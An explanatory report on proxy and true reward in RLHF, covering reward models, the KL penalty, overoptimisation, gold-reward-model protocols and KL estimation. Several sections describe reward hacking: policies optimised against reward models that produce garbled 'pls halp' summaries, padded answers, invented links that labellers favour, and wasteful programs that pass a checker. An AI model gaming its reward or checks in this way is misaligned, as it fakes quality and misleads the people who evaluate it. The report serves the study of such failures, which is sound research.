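# True reward against proxy reward in RLHF: why studies plot both, what the gap says about the reward model, and how the KL coefficient changes it

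## What are the proxy reward and the true reward, and why is one curve not enough?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. It is now one of several training stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

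People cannot judge every answer that a language model produces during RLHF training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. They then train the language model to score well with it. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality that the developers want is the true reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". Researchers plot two curves because the proxy reward can differ from the true reward.

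### From human comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The version before RLHF is called the reference policy.

Next come the comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. To turn such marks into a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

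P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss:

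loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores both answers the same, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the loser 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, points out that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a proxy reward of 3 means nothing until someone fixes the zero point.

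Developers can then optimise against the score in several ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, makes the better-scoring ones more probable, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights.

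### The objective and the KL penalty

Developers who use PPO rarely maximise the proxy reward alone. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − beta × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy. E is the average over prompts x and over answers y that π gives to them, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. Beta, the KL coefficient, is a number that the developers choose. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π's distribution of answers has moved from π₀'s. For one prompt it is

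KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over answers y of π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

and the objective averages this over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each of them half the time. After some training the policy gives A 90% of the time. Answer A has become 1.8 times as probable as before, and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59. Answer B has become 0.2 times as probable, and that logarithm is −1.61. Weighting each by how often the policy now gives the answer yields 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always gives A lies at log 2, or 0.69 nats. Now let the reward model score A at 2 and B at 1:

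| Share of answer A | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Objective, beta = 0.5 | Objective, beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.97 |

At the larger beta, the last step from 90% to 100% costs more in KL than it earns in reward. At the smaller beta it pays. (The best policy under this objective has a closed form, so nobody needs to find it by trial in a case this small.)

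In practice, KL is much higher than 0.69. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gave once in a thousand times has a KL of 6.9 nats from the reference, and in a long answer the contributions of the individual words add up.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the reward model's score can be trusted only for answers like those.

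### Why a rising proxy curve is weak evidence

During a training run, developers watch the average proxy reward climb. The algorithm maximises this reward, so it should climb whether or not the answers get better. If a reward model were trained on labels from coin flips, it would still score some answers higher than others, and PPO would still find the high-scoring ones, so the curve would rise. A rising proxy curve shows that the optimiser works (a flat one often means a bug), but not that the answers are improving.

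The score also doesn't show whether a gain is deserved. If the reward model overrates long answers, an answer can gain a point by being more helpful or by being longer, and PPO reinforces both. Lambert describes undeserved gains from verbose, confident-sounding answers that help no more than plainer ones, and from repeated rare tokens (words or fragments of words) that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model's training.

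Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The common version is a later paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the regularity is that answers with high scores tend to be good. The reward model learned this from answers that nobody had yet optimised against its score, and training applies pressure by optimising answers for that score.

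*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, a term Stiennon and colleagues had already used. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in much the same way and calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law. In a milder form, both rewards rise, but the true reward rises less. If the proxy reward rises from 1 to 2 while the true reward rises from 1 to 1.4, the reward model has overestimated the improvement, but the answers are still getting better. A proxy curve alone can't distinguish this case from overoptimisation, because it rises in both.

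Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task, by the same metric. An overoptimised policy may get high scores from the reward model on new prompts too, because the problem is in the metric itself. The two are easy to confuse, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote that optimising against their reward model eventually "overfits".

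Testing on held-out prompts, the standard guard against overfitting, would miss overoptimisation altogether if the same reward model scored the answers. Detecting it requires a different measure of the answers. The two problems are still related, because a reward model can overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy then exploits the resulting errors along with others.

### Where the two-curve plot comes from

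The practice of plotting both rewards in RLHF goes back to Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries from paid labellers and trained reward models and policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In their main result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

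The team then asked how far one can optimise against a reward model before its evaluations become useless. They took an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on roughly 47,000 comparisons going by the label counts in the paper's appendix, and ran PPO against it with a range of KL coefficients. This produced policies at different distances from the reference policy. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The plot shows how often labellers preferred the policy's summaries, and how often the reward model predicted that they would, against the degree of optimisation. The two can share an axis because a difference between Bradley-Terry scores converts directly into a predicted rate of preference.

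The summaries improved with light optimisation against the reward model. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its score was anti-correlated with human preference. A team that had only the proxy curve would have picked one of the worst policies as its best.

The appendix gives the KL distance from the reference policy for several trained policies. Three PPO policies trained against this same reward model, which may not be the ones in the plot, ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats with KL coefficients (beta) of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, so halving beta multiplied the distance by five. The paper's final policies, trained against newer reward models with beta at 0.05, ended at 18 nats for the smaller policy and 14 for the larger. The heavily overoptimised policy whose samples the paper prints was at about 250 nats. Over a 48-token summary,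 that is more than 5 nats per token, so the policy typically chose tokens that it had made well over a hundred times as probable as they were under the reference policy.

One of those samples summarizes a post from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continues with a string of question marks and a profane plea for change. Summaries of unrelated posts contain the same misspelling of "postpones", and several end with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

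The pleas for help may come from a correlation in the reward model's training comparisons. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, a subject on which people do ask for advice, so a closing question would often have been a sign of a faithful summary. In a separate test, the team appended "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times in three. The tested reward model was a successor of the one in the plot, so the link is a guess, but it shows how optimizing against a reward model could turn a harmless correlation into "pls halp".

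The larger reward model agreed with labellers less often on summaries from the final policy, even though that policy was only moderately optimised. Agreement was 69.7% on pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 62.3% on pairs from the RLHF policy of the same size. Part of that drop is probably because the RLHF pairs were harder to compare, since labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points.

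The team also tried other proxies, using best-of-n sampling with n as high as 2,048. One was ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Selecting summaries by ROUGE made quality peak sooner, and at a much lower level, than selecting by any of three reward models. That the worse proxy peaked sooner is the first hint that the point where the two curves diverge might depend on how good the reward model is.

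All of this evidence comes from one task, and the PPO plot comes from one early reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open reproduction of the summarisation pipeline, in which the gains from RLHF again grew with model size. This is better evidence for the gains than for the downturn. The downturn was hard to study mainly because of cost, since every point on the human curve requires a new batch of paid comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the labellers with a fixed, larger reward model, called the gold reward model.

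"True" reward always means some chosen measurement, and human judgement is imperfect too. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier summarisation project produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained and monitored their own labellers closely. Those labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

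### A warning about the letter beta

Here beta always means the KL coefficient, and a larger beta holds the policy closer to the reference policy. Gao and colleagues fit curves to the true reward with two coefficients, alpha and beta, where beta sets how strongly the true reward bends downward as KL grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same letters. In this report, the fitted coefficients are a and b instead.

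Aouad and colleagues use beta for the noise in human comparisons, where a larger value makes the labels depend less on the real difference in quality. Liu and colleagues write the KL coefficient as tau. In work that borrows from statistical physics, beta is often an inverse temperature, the reciprocal of the KL coefficient. An inverse temperature of 20 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.05, and raising the inverse temperature means more optimisation. A claim about "large beta" in one paper can therefore mean the opposite in another.

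## Where does the "true" reward in the plot come from?

No one can measure the quality of an answer directly, so every study that plots a true reward uses a stand-in. Stiennon and colleagues paid people to compare summaries. Other studies have used a larger reward model, a reward model trained on comparisons that weren't used to train the proxy, a strong language model as a judge, or an automatic check of correctness. The true curve has the faults of its stand-in, and the plot can't show any faults that the proxy shares.

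### Human ratings

Human judgement defines many tasks, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) observes that for these tasks, one can learn about the reward only by asking people.

The cost of human labels limits how many points a human curve can have and how precise each one can be. If labellers judge n pairs and the true preference rate is near 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Reducing that error to one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. A curve with 20 such points would need 50,000, about three quarters of the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected in total.

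Ratings also combine things that researchers may want to measure separately, such as a summary's quality and its length. The summarisation policies had learned to write longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for the RLHF policies' summaries over the human-written ones dropped by about 5%, although labellers still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. Whether that third belongs in the true reward depends on how long the summaries should have been, which the researchers had to decide.

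Even in this study, the labellers were substitutes for the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues wanted to fit formulas to the true curve, which takes many more measurements than showing that the curve bends. The differences they needed to detect were also small, so each point would have required a large number of human labels. Their gold reward model made this affordable. The procedure has five steps:

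1. Choose a gold reward model and freeze it. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that used human feedback to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions.
2. Take a policy that has had only supervised fine-tuning, and sample pairs of answers to the same prompts.
3. Score both answers in each pair with the gold model and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, without exception. The team made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% of them to measure how well the proxies predict unseen labels.
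4. Train proxy reward models on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Their training data recorded which answer won, but not the gold scores. (The team also trained two smaller proxies, but dropped them because they did little better than chance.)
5. Optimise against one proxy, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and score the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold score has no influence on the optimisation.

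The noiseless labels in step 3 make the proxy exaggerate small differences. If the gold model scores one answer 0.2 points above another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better answer a 55% chance of winning, but the label always marks it as the winner. Gao and colleagues corrected for this after the experiments by rescaling each proxy's scores to match the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

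Scoring answers with a gold model takes only computing time, so researchers can get true scores for far more answers than they could pay people to rate. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with n as high as 60,000. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both a proxy and a gold model. This produced 12.5 million scored answers and took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

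The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates real RLHF, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture. If the two models were equally capable, the proxy might learn to copy the gold model almost perfectly, and there would be little to study.

### Noise, scale and other model families

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the protocol with openly available models, and Aouad and colleagues scaled it up in September 2026. In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. A label is wrong if it contradicts the gold model's ranking.

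| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | 6B | 7B | 70B |
| Proxy reward models | 3M to 3B | 7M to 1.3B | 0.6B to 4B |
| Comparisons | 100,000 | 46,000 | up to 300,000 |
| Wrong labels | none | none or 25% | none or 33.6% |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 60,000 | 12,500 | 8,192 |
| Trains a policy with PPO | yes | yes | no |

Coste and colleagues mainly changed the labels, by making one version of their dataset with clean labels and another with 25% of the labels flipped. They did this because human annotators typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, so perfectly consistent labels make a proxy easier to train than any real reward model.

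The flat 25% matches how often people disagree, but not which pairs they disagree about. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers disagree mostly about pairs with similar scores. Aouad and colleagues built this into their noisy variant by drawing each label at random with the probability that the gold scores imply. Over their 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing labels at random, but found that it made their results noisier.

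Both forms of noise average out with enough comparisons, because the better answer still wins more often than it loses. Real labelling errors may not average out. Labellers can consistently prefer longer answers or a confident tone, and more comparisons from the same people then strengthen that preference in the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues also used different model families for the two roles. Their gold model is built on Meta's Llama and their proxies on Alibaba's Qwen3, whereas Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed model instead of training a policy. They then either picked the best answer by proxy reward or reweighted the answers to imitate KL-penalised training. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

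### Holding back half of the human labels

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each (the paper calls them preference models). They trained the policy against the "train" model and scored the result with the "test" model. This let them check the proxy against human labels without collecting new ones.

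The experiment used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter train model. In another, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gave 49 evaluations per set. The train and test scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, and the test scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust.

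With this method, each reward model learns from only half of the comparisons. The method also detects only part of the error. If a rare phrase happened to appear mostly in winning answers in the train model's half, the train model may overrate it, but the test model probably won't. However, if the crowdworkers favoured confident answers throughout, both models will have learned to overrate confidence. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways.

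They also collected a human curve for their final model. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from different points in training, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The reward model predicted significantly larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Part of the discrepancy arose because the two sets of scores came from different kinds of conversation. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation written by other models, whereas in the crowdworker test the models being compared wrote all of the assistant's replies. When the team scored the crowdworkers' conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. A gap between two curves is therefore evidence about the reward model only if both measurements use the same answers. The synthetic protocol meets this condition automatically.

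### Model judges and automatic checks

Another option is to prompt a strong language model to pick the better of two answers. This costs less than hiring people, and the judge need not have been trained on the proxy's preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2-Large as the judge. They presented each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. They sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority. Sampling 16 verdicts per pair was expensive, so they used this method only for policies trained with their largest reward models.

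They cite earlier work in which such verdicts correlated well with human ones, but that correlation may not hold for heavily optimised answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that mistakes a stock phrase for valid reasoning.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer directly, so studies often use accuracy as the true reward. The check is easy to run and doesn't favor long or confident answers, but it measures only what its designers included. In another example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a checker runs the visible tests on a program but doesn't measure how much computing power or memory the program uses, so a wasteful program that passes gets full marks. The policy can exploit this flaw without understanding it, as long as it sometimes produces wasteful programs and is rewarded for them.

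For the same reason, an automatic check works better as the true reward when nobody is optimising against it. Many of the tasks RLHF was designed for, such as giving advice or summarising a post, have no such check.

### Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

The main objection to the synthetic protocol is that the two reward models may make the same mistakes. Suppose an answer's proxy reward is q + s + u and its gold reward is q + s + v, where q is the answer's real quality, s is the error both models make, u is the error only the proxy makes, and v is the error only the gold model makes. The gap in the plot is then u − v, which leaves out the shared error s.

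Suppose that real quality q, shared error s, the proxy's own error u and the gold model's own error v vary independently among the reference policy's answers. Each is normally distributed with a mean of zero, q has a variance of 1, and s and u each have a variance of 0.3. Among answers with a proxy reward of 1.6, an average of 1.0 comes from real quality, 0.3 from shared error and 0.3 from the proxy's own error. The gold model's own error still averages zero because the selection did not depend on it, so the average gold reward is 1.3. The plot shows a gap of 0.3, but the gap between proxy reward and real quality is 0.6. Stronger selection increases both the proxy's own error, which appears in the plotted gap, and the shared error, which does not.

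Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models have in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five at each size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same reward data, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the same source, the 25 had almost the same accuracy. For summarisation at the largest size, the average was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

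The models differed more when the team used one of them to pick the best of n answers. That model gave its choices the highest scores, and models that shared its pretraining also rated them highly, but models from other pretraining runs rated them significantly lower. Since all of the models had learned from the same preference data, the extra agreement came from the shared pretraining, and it persisted in larger models. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that Bai and colleagues' design may understate the problem, because its train and test models started from language models pretrained on the same data.

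Reward models with different pretraining still share some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RLHF against reward models from five different pretraining runs, the share rose to roughly half for three of the five. Training against the average of all five gave the same result. In summarisation, training against the average doubled summary length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. If one of these reward models had served as the gold model for another, much of this drift would have counted as improvement.

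The choice of evaluator also changes the plot in this study. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the same RLHF policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and with the prompted PaLM 2 judge, which was not trained on that data. The judge's scores showed more overoptimisation, with win rates that fell as KL grew. This supports the objection, since the evaluator more similar to the proxies gave more favourable results. It doesn't prove it, because the study had no human ratings of these policies, and PaLM 2 may have marked the answers down because of its own biases.

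The objection applies a little differently to Gao and colleagues' plots. Their proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so they learned its mistakes along with its good judgements. In the plot, those mistakes count as true reward by definition. The plot correctly shows how far a proxy falls short of this gold model, but the proxy may fall short of human judgement by a different amount. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models is one reason the results might not transfer.

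The plotted gap could also be too wide. The gold model is itself learned, and heavily optimised answers can be unlike anything in its training data, so it might undervalue some that people would like. I still expect the gap to be too narrow in most cases, because the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found are large and the noiseless labels make the proxy's task easier than human labels would.

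Neither problem casts much doubt on overoptimisation itself. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall despite whatever errors the models shared, and Stiennon and colleagues had already seen a downturn with human labellers. The problems cast more doubt on the numbers, because human ratings might not peak at the same KL distance as a gold reward, or fall by the same amount afterwards. Aouad and colleagues' 2026 study used different model families, which should reduce errors from shared pretraining, but without human ratings there is no way to tell by how much.

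### When the labels differ from what people want

In an online discussion of the 2022 paper, its first author, Leo Gao (writing as leogao), distinguished three problems. A reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, it fits its labels imperfectly, and the labels may not reflect what people want. A gold model can reveal the first two problems but not the third, because its own scores are the only standard for judging the labels. In the summary he posted with the paper, Gao suggested that the third plausibly contains most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches its designers' intentions.

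The paper names this as the study's main limitation. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The paper's example is a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The same thing happens with text. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken web links, even though links are very easy to check. In earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source text, and the policy learned to copy heavily.

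A curve of human ratings would not have revealed either problem. If crowdworkers like links but rarely open them, a policy that invents links will raise both proxy reward and human ratings. To see the problem, someone has to judge the answers more carefully than the labellers did, for instance by opening the links.

Comparing labellers' choices with researchers' gives a rough idea of the size of this gap. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. They found that crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for Stiennon and colleagues. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since open-ended conversations are probably harder to compare than short summaries. Researchers also disagree among themselves, so not all disagreement means that the labellers wanted the wrong thing.

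## How is the plot built, and how should its axes be read?

A study that has a source of true reward still needs a horizontal axis that measures the amount of optimisation and a vertical scale that makes true and proxy reward comparable. These choices can move a peak, stretch a decline or produce a gap that isn't in the data.

### The horizontal axis

Training steps are the easiest quantity to plot on the horizontal axis, but how far one step moves the policy depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the KL coefficient. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy moved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one in the same number of steps. Best-of-n has no training steps, and its own measure, n, does not apply to PPO.

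KL distance from the reference policy is defined for both methods. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure how much optimisation has been done. For example, drawing answers from the reference policy until one falls in the top 1% by proxy reward gives a KL of −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Raising the threshold to the top 0.1% adds another 2.3 nats.

Most studies then space the axis by the square root of KL. The earlier example with two answers, A and B, whose scores differ by one point, shows why. Moving the share of A from 50% to 60% raises the average reward by 0.1 and adds 0.020 nats of KL. Moving it from 50% to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 but adds 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The reward curve therefore bends from the start when plotted against KL, but is almost straight when plotted against the square root of KL.

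Bai and colleagues give a general argument in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for why reward should be roughly linear in the square root of KL near the reference policy. KL is zero at the reference policy and can't be negative, so for small changes to the policy it grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because the reference policy hasn't been optimised for this reward and so isn't at a maximum. Their reward curves were roughly straight against the square root of KL for much of training, which they took as a sign that most of RLHF stays in this small-change region.

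They also guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on reward. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit of this shape in 2026, for a model in which the rewards of possible answers are normally distributed. Measured in standard deviations of reward, the gain can't exceed KL/t + t/2 for any positive number t. The best choice of t is √(2 × KL), which gives

gain ≤ √(2 × KL)

So 2 nats can buy at most 2 standard deviations of reward, and 8 nats at most 4.

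On a square-root axis that runs from 0 to 100 nats, the midpoint is 25 nats. Early training therefore takes up more of the plot than it would on a linear axis, and a late decline looks steeper because it is drawn across less width.

KL can level off or fall as training goes on. Gao and colleagues found that it rose almost steadily, roughly with the square of the number of steps, when there was no KL penalty, and levelled off under larger penalties. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), KL under ordinary RLHF instead rose past its final value and then fell as training converged, tracing a hook. Two checkpoints on such a path can have the same KL and different rewards, so a reader needs to know their order. A rule that stops training at a target KL may also stop it too early.

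### Estimating KL during training

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate KL from samples. They draw an answer from the current policy, add up its tokens' log-probabilities under that policy, and subtract the total for the same tokens under the reference policy. If the totals are −40 and −52, the answer contributes 12 nats. The average over many answers is an unbiased estimate of KL.

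The KL estimate computed from sampled answers can be noisy. Answers that are more probable under the reference policy than under the current one contribute negative amounts. *Better Estimation of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the whole estimate can therefore be negative, although KL itself never is, and proposes an estimator that replaces part of the sampling with exact averages.

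Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, measured the noise in KL estimates using two normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the KL, so an average over 256 samples would be negative about one time in five. This relative noise is greatest near the start of training, when the KL is small. By contrast, for normal distributions with a KL of 10 nats, the standard deviation is less than half the KL.

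Schulman had often used half the square of the log-ratio instead. This estimate can't be negative and varies much less when the two policies are close, but it is biased. In his example it was 0.2% too high at 0.005 nats and 25% too high at 0.5 nats. The relative error is about half the KL, so at a true KL of 10 nats the estimate would be about 60.

Coste and colleagues used this formula for their PPO plots. Suppose a 200-token answer has a true KL of 0.05 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. If the bias behaves as in the bell-curve example, applying the formula to each token and adding the results gives about 10.25 nats, while applying it once to the whole answer gives about 60. They don't specify in their appendix which they did. They caution that their PPO and best-of-n axes have different scales, partly because of how they calculated KL.

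A third estimator, (r − 1) − log r, removes the bias, where r is the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. Since r − 1 averages to zero over the policy's own samples, adding it to −log r leaves the average unchanged, and it cancels much of the noise when the policies are close. Schulman found this estimator at least as steady as the squared version in both of his tests. When the policies are far apart, it becomes noisier than the plain log-ratio because a few rare samples have a very large r. In the bell-curve example, this happens beyond about 0.6 nats, so the estimator suits single tokens better than whole answers.

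The estimate is also unbiased only for tokens drawn from the policy being scored, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. That rules out text from an earlier checkpoint and text generated with the least likely tokens cut off, a common setting for producing cleaner answers. Coste and colleagues used that setting to generate answers but turned it off for PPO training.

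### The KL of best-of-n

For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate KL from n alone. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. The reference policy's own answers are spread evenly over the ranks. The best of n answers has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, so its log-ratio to the reference policy is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

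KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Going from 1,024 answers to 60,000 multiplies the cost by almost 60 and adds only 4 nats, so best-of-n curves end early.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. Papers had treated it as exact for years. The derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, but a language model can produce the same answer twice. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, the KL of a policy that always gives the better answer, however large n becomes. The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

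They also show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't. If the highest-scoring answer to a prompt has a probability of 1%, the true KL for that prompt can't exceed 4.6 nats, even with 60,000 samples.

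Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate, which uses the reference policy's probability of the selected answer and never exceeds the old formula's value. Correcting the KL moves points left without changing their height. The correction can't change whether the true reward falls or at which n it peaks, but it can change the KL at which a study reports the peak. Aouad and colleagues still used the old formula in 2026 as the conventional coordinate.

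### One pool of samples for every n

The simplest way to measure best-of-64 is to run it many times and average the winners' true rewards. Each run uses 64 answers to produce one number, and measuring best-of-32 requires a new batch. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a method that needs fewer answers, and later studies adopted it.

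Draw one pool of N answers to a prompt and sort it by proxy reward, worst first. Now consider every possible group of n answers from the pool. The answer at position i wins in exactly those groups whose other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. The weighted average of the true rewards is an unbiased estimate for best-of-n, and the same pool serves every n up to N.

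Suppose that four answers, from lowest to highest proxy reward, have true rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. For n = 1 the estimate is the plain average, 0.475. For n = 2 there are six pairs. The second answer has the higher proxy reward in one of them, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate is (0.4 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5)/6, or 0.62. The estimate is 0.60 for n = 3 and 0.50 for n = 4, so four samples are enough to plot a curve that peaks at n = 2 and then declines.

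That curve is smooth partly because neighbouring points share the same answers, so its smoothness is not evidence of accuracy. The right-hand end, where any overoptimisation would appear, is the least certain part, because when n equals N there is only one group and each prompt contributes a single answer. Over Aouad and colleagues' 128 prompts, if the true rewards of the selected answers vary by about one standard deviation, the last point has a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations.

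The familiar rise and fall of the gold reward appears only in the average over many prompts, so a reader can learn very little from a single prompt. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

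### The vertical axis

Subtracting the reference policy's average from each curve settles the zero point, and both curves then show gains.

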